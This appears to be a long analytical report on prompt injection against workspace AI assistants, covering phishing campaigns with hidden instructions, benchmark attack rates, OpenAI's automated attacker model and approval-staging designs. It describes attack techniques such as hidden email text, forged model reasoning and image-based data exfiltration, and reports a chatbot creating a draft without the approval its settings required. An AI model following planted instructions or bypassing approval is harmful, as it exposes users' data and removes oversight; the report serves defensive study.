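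Barracuda's report of 7 October 2026 is some of the best evidence that criminals are trying prompt injection on assistants. It analyses a campaign in which each email targeted both the recipient and their assistant. The email carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen credentials or malware. The password was in the message, and the protection made the attachment harder for security software to inspect. The email also contained hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present it as genuine or urgent. The sample Barracuda studied came from a public-sector domain and had the same address as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal mail. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and finding hidden text in an email shows only that somebody tried to manipulate an assistant, not that the assistant obeyed.

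Attackers have also written hidden text for AI systems that filter email. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a message of 6 September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden instructions to classify it as harmless. In 2026 the email security firm Sublime Security found phishing emails padded with invisible newsletters and a whole romance novel, apparently to make them seem innocent to a filter. Luke Wescott, an engineer at the firm, told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases in a week but had not seen the trick work. Unlike a workspace assistant, a filter can't send files or edit records.

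Google's researchers searched the public web more systematically, using Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each match was suspicious, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

Many of the real attempts were pranks, or came from website owners who wanted to influence AI summaries, promote their business or keep AI systems away. One attempt sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and Google's example of these was a website author's experiment. Others contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The researchers found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security firms published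 in 2025.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no total with this figure, so the increase could be a handful of pages or a great many. The search would also miss unfamiliar wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email, calendars and business records, the sources that matter most for a workspace assistant. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

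Nobody has a reliable figure for how often planted instructions arrive in company mailboxes. Email providers can scan for hidden text, but hidden text has other uses. In February 2026 Microsoft saw a sharp rise in emails containing invisible characters that can carry instructions to a model, but found no instructions in the sample it read. ITPro reports that in about 96% of the flagged emails, spammers had put the characters inside words such as "funding" to stop filters from recognising those words. Counting emails with invisible characters would have greatly exaggerated the number of prompt injections, and would have missed an email like EchoLeak's, whose instructions were in visible text.

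A firm may be unable to tell whether an attack has succeeded, even if it searches all the logs it controls. ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request that sent the data out came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software on the firm's computers might have no record of it.

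## How often do such attacks succeed against current models?

Researchers measure attack success by planting instructions in a test and counting how often the model follows them. In an independent comparison from December 2026, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts about 2% of the time against the most resistant models and 94% of the time against the least resistant. The same model can score very differently on two tests, so an attack success rate means little without details of the test.

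### What a test fixes

Many of the independent figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security. Its benchmark for indirect prompt injection grew out of a public competition in which participants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes, describe the competition. In a post on the results, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model was immune.

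Test designers first choose scenarios, which set the agent's task, its tools and the harm that counts as a successful attack. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses 28 Gray Swan scenarios. In some the model writes code, in some it calls tools, and in others it operates a computer through its screen. The attackers try to steal private data, destroy data, take over a system or make a payment.

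Testers also choose which attacks to use. Gray Swan's competition produced far more than they needed, so they removed duplicates and kept 1,130 that worked well across several models. These are probably much more effective than an average criminal's first attempt. But people wrote them against particular models, which makes the test harder for those models than for later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the competition, so Anthropic warns that its score is not directly comparable with the others.

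Measured success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts and on which safeguards are in place. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra filters it adds in its products, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have filters. Success rates also depend on whether the attacker works from a fixed list or revises each attack after seeing how the model responds.

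In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5 followed injected instructions 0.2% of the time at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark, but this one uses 1,810 attacks from two rounds of competition. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the other Gray Swan benchmark, the rate for Sol was 20.0% with the same number of attempts. Because the two benchmarks give different results for the same model, Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% do not show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra.

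Gray Swan's own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, is more useful for ranking models from different companies. Its scores are probabilities of compromise across 15 different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch reporting, says Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings.

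Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. A firm that builds its own assistant on an open-weight model can't assume it is as well protected as the best closed models. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter made a similar point about firms that host such models themselves.

### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

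P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding could explain much of this gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% also rounds to 0.2% and would give 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, where a single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give about 38% within 15 attempts, but the reported rate is 20.0%.

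The formula overestimates because it treats every scenario as equally difficult. If p_i is the success rate in scenario i and there are n scenarios, the average is:

P(k) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Another 14 attempts add nothing in a scenario where the attacks never work, and add little in one where they often work, because only the first success counts. If attacks on Opus 5 always failed in 27 of the 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the other, the average success rate would be 0.2% at one attempt and 2.1% within 15, close to what Anthropic reports. Anthropic does not publish the success rate for each scenario, so this is only one pattern that fits.

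Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker can make more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Many of the scenarios in which the first ten attempts failed were evidently much harder to attack than average.

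Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much success rates can vary between scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. It succeeded in 0.54% of the attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. Every success came in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one scenario. It understates the risk to a firm whose assistant does the kind of work in which attacks succeed, since an attacker who finds such a weakness will keep using it.

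A low success rate also matters because an attacker can send the same email to many firms. If the attack worked 0.2% of the time, sending it to 10,000 assistants would produce 20 successes on average. If the outcomes were independent, 347 assistants would be enough for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic notes that a single text planted on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

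This calculation leaves out several reasons an attack might fail. Email filters may stop the message, many assistants will never open it, and most attackers won't write attacks as good as the benchmark's. The outcomes also won't be independent, because firms that use the same product for similar work share its weaknesses. One message might fail everywhere or succeed at many firms at once.

### Attackers who adapt

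A test with a fixed list of attacks becomes less informative as developers train their models to resist those attacks. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 agent tasks, became a standard reference, and newer benchmarks have built on it. Anthropic now says its models have saturated most public benchmarks, meaning their scores are too close to perfect to distinguish one model from the next.

Good scores on such a benchmark can mislead, because a model that resists every known attack may still fall for a new one. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that Anthropic cites, found that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar conclusion from its early experiments on agents. It recommended adaptive evaluations and suggested looking at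 results for each task as well as the average.

Developers took some time to follow this advice. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent work and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks, Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark. OpenAI has since dropped its old test because recent models saturated it. Anthropic dropped an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason and now supplements its replacement with three tests meant to approximate adaptive attackers.

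For two of these tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and human help. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The third test uses attacks by professional testers on Claude Cowork's browser functions, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table gives Anthropic's results with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards. The first column is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attacks works, and the others are shares of all attempts, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

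| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 look almost equally robust in the first column, but in the browser test, attacks succeeded more than 30 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 did well in every test except the browser one, where it was nearly as weak as Opus 4.8. A firm that chose a model based on one column could badly misjudge how it behaves in another kind of work.

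Safeguards substantially reduced some of these success rates. When Anthropic ran the browser test with one filter that flags suspicious incoming content and another that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of browser work, the model could still be vulnerable in about 2% of cases with these filters. In the coding test, a simpler safeguard that checks only incoming content reduced the success rate from 0.56% to 0.18%, but attacks still succeeded at least once in four of the 40 scenarios.

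These tests favour the attacker in some ways. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they will attack, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. But the coding test also favoured the newest models, because Shade had developed its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. An attacker trained against Opus 5 from the beginning might do better. Anthropic's earlier cards also included results from a bounty programme in which people directly attacked the newest model at the time, but Anthropic was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it released the model.

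### A test on office tasks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, comes closer to a workspace assistant's job than Gray Swan's scenarios, which include a good deal of coding. PromptArmor, the security firm behind several of the demonstrations against commercial assistants, started with GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, and used software to add attacks modelled on ones it had found in real products. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. An attack counts as successful only if a program confirms that it achieved something serious, such as stealing data, planting ransomware or manipulating a system.

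Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models PromptArmor tested. Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor added later, had the lowest rate at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%. The rate was 10.0% for both Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the highest rate at 91.4%, while the next Grok version in the table, Grok 4.7, had a rate of 33.3%. A firm's exposure can therefore change greatly when a vendor replaces the model behind its assistant.

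The order among the leaders is uncertain. PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points for Astra and 4.2 for Opus 5, and the difference between the two models is smaller than that. The true margins may be wider, because some runs may repeat the same case, and a repeat gives a firm less information than a run of a new case. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which would fit 42 cases with five runs each. The 2.4% for Carbon would then represent five successful runs, which could all come from a single case.

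PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. It advertises that *FrontierBreach* has higher attack success rates on leading models than other benchmarks do, which suggests it chose or developed attacks to achieve high rates. Model developers have the opposite incentive when they select tests for a system card. Still, PromptArmor's interests don't easily explain the large differences between models, and Google's models also came first in Gray Swan's tracker.

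### GPT-Red

Human testers are too slow to produce as many attacks as training requires. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to automate the search for attacks on its browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger attempt.

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trains to attack other models. In each training scenario, it plants an instruction in one piece of content it controls, such as the body of an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page. A second model, the defender, works on an ordinary task that involves the content. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender follows the planted instruction. The defender earns one if it ignores the instruction and also completes its task, so it gets no reward for refusing to do anything. Both models train at the same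 time, so as the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in recreated scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, which GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked the AI agent that manages a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

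OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the GPT-5.6 models. One type of attack forges the model's private reasoning, which Ye and colleagues found very effective. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for interviews about a database product. The agent finds a file containing forged reasoning about a supposed system rule that requires it to upload an internal folder to an outside address. GPT-5.1 uploaded the folder, but GPT-5.6 ignored the forged reasoning and continued the search. When attackers sent such forgeries directly, as users, they succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

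Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol, but these are attacks by the user, and a workspace assistant's main problem is text from other people. For OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It adds that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that an attacker will break into a working product. After further training of the same kind, the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%, according to OpenAI.

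OpenAI says this training left the models' ordinary abilities intact and did not make them refuse legitimate requests. It is less clear how well the protection works against attackers other than GPT-Red. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's indirect tests but the weakest by a wide margin in Anthropic's comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for Sol. Luna may have learned to resist the kinds of attack it met in training without gaining as much protection against others.

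Astra's results are more encouraging. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol, so the improvement extends to attacks from outside OpenAI, although Astra's safeguards may account for part of it. An attacker with 15 good attempts would still succeed in about one scenario in twelve.

### Are models now robust enough?

Developers arguably have prompt injection largely under control. Attack success rates have fallen quickly, in some tests by a factor of ten or more from one model to the next. They have also fallen in tests with automated attackers and in attacks from outside the company that trained the model, so memorising old benchmarks can't fully explain the drop. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi calls that model's resistance to injection "world class". He thinks the everyday problems of AI models are well on the way to a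 good solution where one is possible.

Willison (2026) agrees that training now makes prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He was discussing an experiment in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. By the usual statistical rule, that many failures would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%, but only for similar attempts by similar people. Willison argues that they don't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail.

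Human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, while OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against the same model in 84%. Newer models resist GPT-Red, but nobody knows how well they would resist a different attacker of similar quality. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, and few criminals could afford to train an equivalent today. However, Kolter already sees attackers becoming more sophisticated, using long passages resembling code that models mistake for genuine instructions.

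Public competitions reduce this problem because they give many people a reason to look for new attacks. CAISI values them for assessing security under adversarial pressure. In an earlier competition, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants got every model to perform every forbidden behaviour many times. But once a competition ends, its attacks become a fixed list, and later models face attacks designed for their predecessors. A low score on that list is better evidence that a model resists old attacks than that it will resist new ones.

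Anthropic and OpenAI also don't report separate injection results for tasks in which the user lets the content determine much of what the assistant does. Ma and colleagues found these tasks riskier in older models. The clerk's request is such a task, so attacks on it could succeed at a much higher rate than the published averages, even against a model that almost never uploads a folder to a stranger's server.

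The evidence on the best models suggests only that an ordinary attacker who sends a familiar kind of injection to one assistant will probably fail. That is a large improvement on 2025, and it makes these models much safer for work in which mistakes are easy to reverse. It does not justify letting an assistant change payment details unchecked, because an attacker can choose the weakest task, practise in private and send the resulting injection to thousands of firms.

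## What does holding a write for approval prevent?

Some injections still succeed against the best models, so a firm may want a check on the model's proposed writes before they change any records. A staged write provides this check only if the software handles each step correctly.

### From tool call to executed change

Staging begins when the model outputs a tool call that would change something. In the clerk's task, one call specifies the packaging supplier, the bank account field and a new number. Before executing the call, the software checks whether it needs approval. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code compares each call with lists of forbidden and permitted patterns. The code blocks forbidden calls, runs permitted ones, and asks the user about any that match neither list.

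If the call needs approval, the software saves it instead of running it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for business software in which the system saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The system then sends a request to the approver the business has designated for that tool. The model receives a message that the change is pending, and can work on the haulage firm's address in the meantime.

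The approval screen displays the saved change, and the approver accepts, edits or rejects it. An edit needs extra care because it creates a new change. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, use hashes to keep track of it. A hash is a short string computed from some content, and in practice any alteration to the content produces a different one. If the manager corrects a digit, their system records hashes of the original change, the edit and the result:

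(H_pre, H_Δ, H_post)

The system will then run only a change whose hash equals H_post, because approval is useless if the system runs a different change from the one the person approved.

For the same reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues have a separate program execute changes instead of the agent. That program holds the credential the outside system requires and checks the approval record before using it. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's own credentials when running commands. Such an agent could make a change without going through the approval step.

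The program also has to check that the target has not changed since the assistant prepared the write. If the assistant stages the stationery supplier's new telephone number on Monday, a colleague enters a correction on Tuesday, and the manager approves the staged change on Wednesday, running it would replace the correct number with the wrong one. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a test of this problem on a working approval system. One session read a file and queued a write, then a second session obtained approval for a newer version and saved it. When the first write was approved, the system rechecked the requester, the file's location, the type of operation and the permission, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer content.

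A version check would have caught this, but it can also block harmless writes. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of a data snapshot that an agent plans to promote. A routine audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. A more precise check tests the facts the decision depends on, such as whether the supplier's bank account is still the one on the approval screen. Either check has to be part of the same indivisible operation as the write, or the data can change between the check and the write.

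Finally, the system logs the event. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a log entry recording only that Alice approved does not identify what she approved, so their log includes the change, the evidence on her screen, her identity, the time and the version of the firm's policy. If an outside system fails partway, the software can retry with an identifier derived from the approval record, and a payment system that recognises the identifier will not pay twice.

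The approach is still mostly a design. The researchers tested the code that checks whether every route to an action includes an approval step, and it made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflows. They did not test whether an agent could get around the approval step in a working product.

### What an approver can stop

With staging, an attack that succeeds against the model produces only a proposal. The probability that it leads to a harmful write is:

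P(harmful write) = P(harmful proposal) × P(approval, given a harmful proposal)

If an attack produced a harmful proposal 2% of the time and approvers accepted 30% of those proposals, it would cause a harmful write 0.6% of the time. Holding writes for approval doesn't rely on the model recognising the attack, so it can protect a firm even from an injection nobody has seen before.

Planted text can't approve a write. An attacker may write in an email that the finance manager has already agreed, and the model may act as if this were true. But the program that executes the write checks for a record from the approval screen, which the model can't create. Ordinary login systems are good at identifying who pressed the button, so the system doesn't have to work out who wrote each sentence in the context, which language models do unreliably.

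Approval is most useful against what Hossain and colleagues call local violations, forbidden actions that a person can recognise from the proposed action alone. Examples are an email to a recipient nobody at the firm knows and the deletion of 400 customer records when the task called for one correction. The approver can reject these without knowing what caused them. The firm also learns from the rejection that the assistant may have read something hostile.

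Highlighting the destination may not be enough to expose a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, though Hossain and colleagues think it is. In their experiment, participants who had the full history available still accepted 10 of 40 local violations on one version of the approval screen and 7 of 40 on another.

An attacker can also choose a change that looks ordinary. The 30% in the example is an average, and approvers might reject almost every mass deletion but accept almost every plausible update to a supplier's record. A new bank account number for a real supplier isn't obviously wrong, and the manager never sees the email that prompted the change.

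### The clerk or the manager

The person who gave the task knows what they asked for. If the clerk had requested only new telephone numbers, they would immediately notice a bank account in the list of changes. The clerk can also respond quickly, which leaves less time for the records to change. But the clerk used an assistant to avoid reading sixty emails, so they can't tell without checking whether one of them announced a new account.

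A second approver can contribute knowledge and authority that the clerk lacks. The finance manager may know that the packaging supplier has used the same bank for years, or that the firm telephones suppliers before changing their accounts. The design in *Guarded Commits* lets a firm specify what qualifications a reviewer needs for each type of action. A second approver may also catch a change that the clerk proposed because of a false summary. However, the manager may not know how the clerk worded the request and may assume the clerk has checked the emails, while the clerk may count on the manager to notice any problem.

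No experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements. For a bank account, a second approver is probably more likely to stop the attack, mainly because the telephone call gets information from a source the attacker doesn't control. The manager should call a number that was on file before this week's email, since an attacker who can plant a false bank account can also plant a false telephone number.

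### What undo adds

A firm could instead let the assistant act without approval and have people correct its mistakes later. *GoEX* (2024) proposes that people judge the results of a model's actions, with an undo function and limits on the possible damage. Undo is also useful alongside approval, because a manager may accept a false bank account and discover the mistake two days later.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state, whoever restores it must not need anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. Changing a bank account number in a firm's records to a false one can meet these conditions until the next payment run. After that, the firm can still restore the old number, but the money has already gone to the attacker.

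Sent mail fails the third condition because deleting a message does not remove what its recipient has learned. *GoEX* suggests saving a copy of an email before deleting it, which makes the deletion reversible but can't undo sending one.

Waghmare and Sufi put actions in five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. A compensable action can't be reversed exactly, but a further action can produce an acceptable result at a limited and predictable cost. A mistaken payment to an honest supplier might qualify, because the supplier would probably refund it. The same payment to a thief would not, even though the assistant would use the same tool, so a tool's name is a poor guide to whether a firm can undo what the tool does.

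Undoing an agent's edit can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to reverse an agent's edit after someone else had changed the same file. Restoring the saved copy always erased the later change. The second method did not restore a file that had changed, which preserved the later work but left the agent's edit in place. The third method merged the versions, removing only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and leaving the file unchanged when they were on the same line. The tests used small artificial files and did not include two people writing at once, which would be harder to handle.

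### What staging leaves open

Staging does not stop a misleading summary from leading an employee to make a harmful change by hand. It also does not stop leaks through actions that the system treats as reading, as in the attack on Rovo. To compare approval rules, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded agent runs from existing benchmarks and checked where each rule would have paused them. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these they could link the success to a particular action.

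| Approval rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also ask about web requests that could carry data out | 29 | 1,904 |

The 11 attack actions that the second rule missed all involved retrieving something from the web. Requiring approval for these actions too added only nine requests in the harmless runs, which seems worthwhile. An assistant that often researched suppliers online would presumably request approval much more often. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. A pause also stops an attack only if the approver rejects the action.

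Requiring approval before the assistant opens a web address doesn't stop the user's browser from loading images, and the browser's image requests carried data out in EchoLeak and the Notion demonstration. An approval screen could leak data in the same way if it loaded the images in a proposed message. Showing image and link addresses as plain text would be safer.

A proposal can also have effects before approval if the system keeps it where other people can see it. A draft in a shared mailbox or a suggested edit in a shared document is already a write. A colleague might send the draft or copy a false account number from it, and another assistant might read any instructions it contains. If outsiders have access to the document, they may already have read the edit by the time someone rejects it. The system should therefore store the proposed change outside the shared document until someone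 approves it.

Most products also allow some writes without approval because they are considered minor. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Writes elsewhere in the user's home directory always need approval, partly because they could alter the agent's own permissions. An attacker may still be able to do harm within the permitted area. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sent messages to its own user without approval, and PromptArmor used those messages to steal files. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, requiring approval only for high-severity actions removed more than 40% of the approval requests in harmless runs, but also halved the number of attack actions that the system would have paused.

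Deciding which actions are minor is difficult even for the people who write the rules. Sufi reviewed 148 tools in the pair's own register, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. The reviewed ratings matched the original ones for only 75 tools and were more severe for 67. Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar problem in records of machine translations that people had checked before publication. They tested a rule that would have published short, apparently low-risk passages without review, but reviewers had made changes in roughly 63% of the additional cases it covered. Many of those changes may have been stylistic, but the rule was a poor predictor of which passages needed attention.

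### How common approval is

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems and found that 15 could ask for approval while the agent was working, and 16 could limit the files, tools or networks an agent could reach. The sample includes many coding tools and some toolkits for building agents, so 15 of 21 is not an estimate of how many workspace assistants offer approval. The 15 include any system that offered approval, even if users could turn it off.

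The systems differ in what they let the approver do. ChatGPT's Actions feature, which connects it to other programs, let the approver allow or deny an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also let the approver edit it. Several products, including Claude Code, had an "always allow" option that removes future requests of the same kind. An approver can't check a detail, such as a bank account number, unless the request shows it. Wang and colleagues found that some requests gave almost no information about the action, while others showed the full command or the exact changes to a file.

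Wang and colleagues treat the popularity of human controls as evidence that they are more reliable than automated ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because approval is also easy to build and lets a vendor pass responsibility to the user. Their survey relied on public documentation, which may not match how a product behaves.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products in late May and early June 2026. They set up new accounts, gave the products access to a Gmail account or a folder where possible, and asked them to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

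| Product | When it asked for approval | What users could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | By default, but not always under "Needs approval" | Turn off automatic approvals while keeping the tool |
| Claude Cowork | For some actions, such as deleting files | Withdraw folder access from an existing session within the app |
| ChatGPT chat mode | For every action covered by a permission | Approve actions in advance |
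| ChatGPT agent mode | Never | Set permissions for its remote browser |
| Codex | By default, with an optional automated reviewer | Turn on the reviewer for some tools only |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the permission for drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They concluded that a model sometimes decides whether the user has already given permission. The draft did little harm because the researchers had asked for it. But if a model makes that decision from the conversation, planted text that resembles the user's words might influence it, and the approval step would lose its main advantage over the model's own judgement.

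In ChatGPT's chat mode, Michael and Roesner had to approve every action that used their Gmail connection. In agent mode, ChatGPT could reach the same mailbox through its remote browser, where they could not approve or deny its actions. The products may have changed since June, but a firm that relies on approval needs to check every way its assistant can reach the same data.

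## Why can an approver see the write and miss its cause?

An approval screen usually shows only the assistant's next action, but that action may be harmful because of something the assistant read or did much earlier. Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that asks to send a file to an auditor. The approver can check every detail of the request, find nothing wrong, and still approve something the user has prohibited.

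### Local and cumulative violations

The user allowed the agent to send the auditor only summary totals, but instructions planted in a vendor's note led it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asked for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, an approver has to connect the restriction in the original request, the earlier step that copied the rows, and the file now waiting to go out. According to Hossain and colleagues, a conventional approval request describes the pending action incompletely and omits the restriction and the history.

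They call the auditor case a cumulative violation because an approver can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to the agent's earlier steps or to the data behind the file. To recognise a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, an approver needs only the user's policy and the proposed action.

The distinction also depends on how fully the screen describes the action. If it showed the contents of report.csv next to the words "summary totals only", an approver might notice the individual invoices without knowing how they got there. But if the planted instructions had made the agent include a confidential project's invoices in the totals, the file would contain only totals, and the approver could find the problem only by checking how the file was produced.

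The false bank account in the supplier example is even harder to catch, because it violates no restriction in the clerk's request. An approver who had the request and the full history would still have to notice that a courier should not be supplying another company's bank details.

### Why the history stays out of sight

An approver who opened the courier's notice might not see the planted paragraph, because attackers can hide text from people while the assistant still receives it. The approver may also have no reason to open the notice. The assistant could have read it dozens of steps before proposing the change, or in an earlier session from which it kept notes.

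Many products let users look through logs of the assistant's tool calls. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the length and complexity of these logs make inspection "prohibitively difficult in practice". An approver would have to read the whole log to find one relevant step, without knowing what to look for.

The harmful action may also fit the task. For Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's current work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Marking messages as read is a normal part of sorting email, so the action would not look strange in a log.

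In most scenarios, participants also had to keep any sign of the harmful action out of the agent's final message. A language model judged whether they had, so the results don't show how many of the 8,648 successful attacks a person would have noticed.

An approver who did not give the task, such as the finance manager, has even less information to judge by, because a proposed update to a supplier's record is what the clerk's task should produce.

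Even an approver who reads the source carefully may not recognize an injection in it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause. One might claim that the recipient's assistant already had authority to send acknowledgements, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

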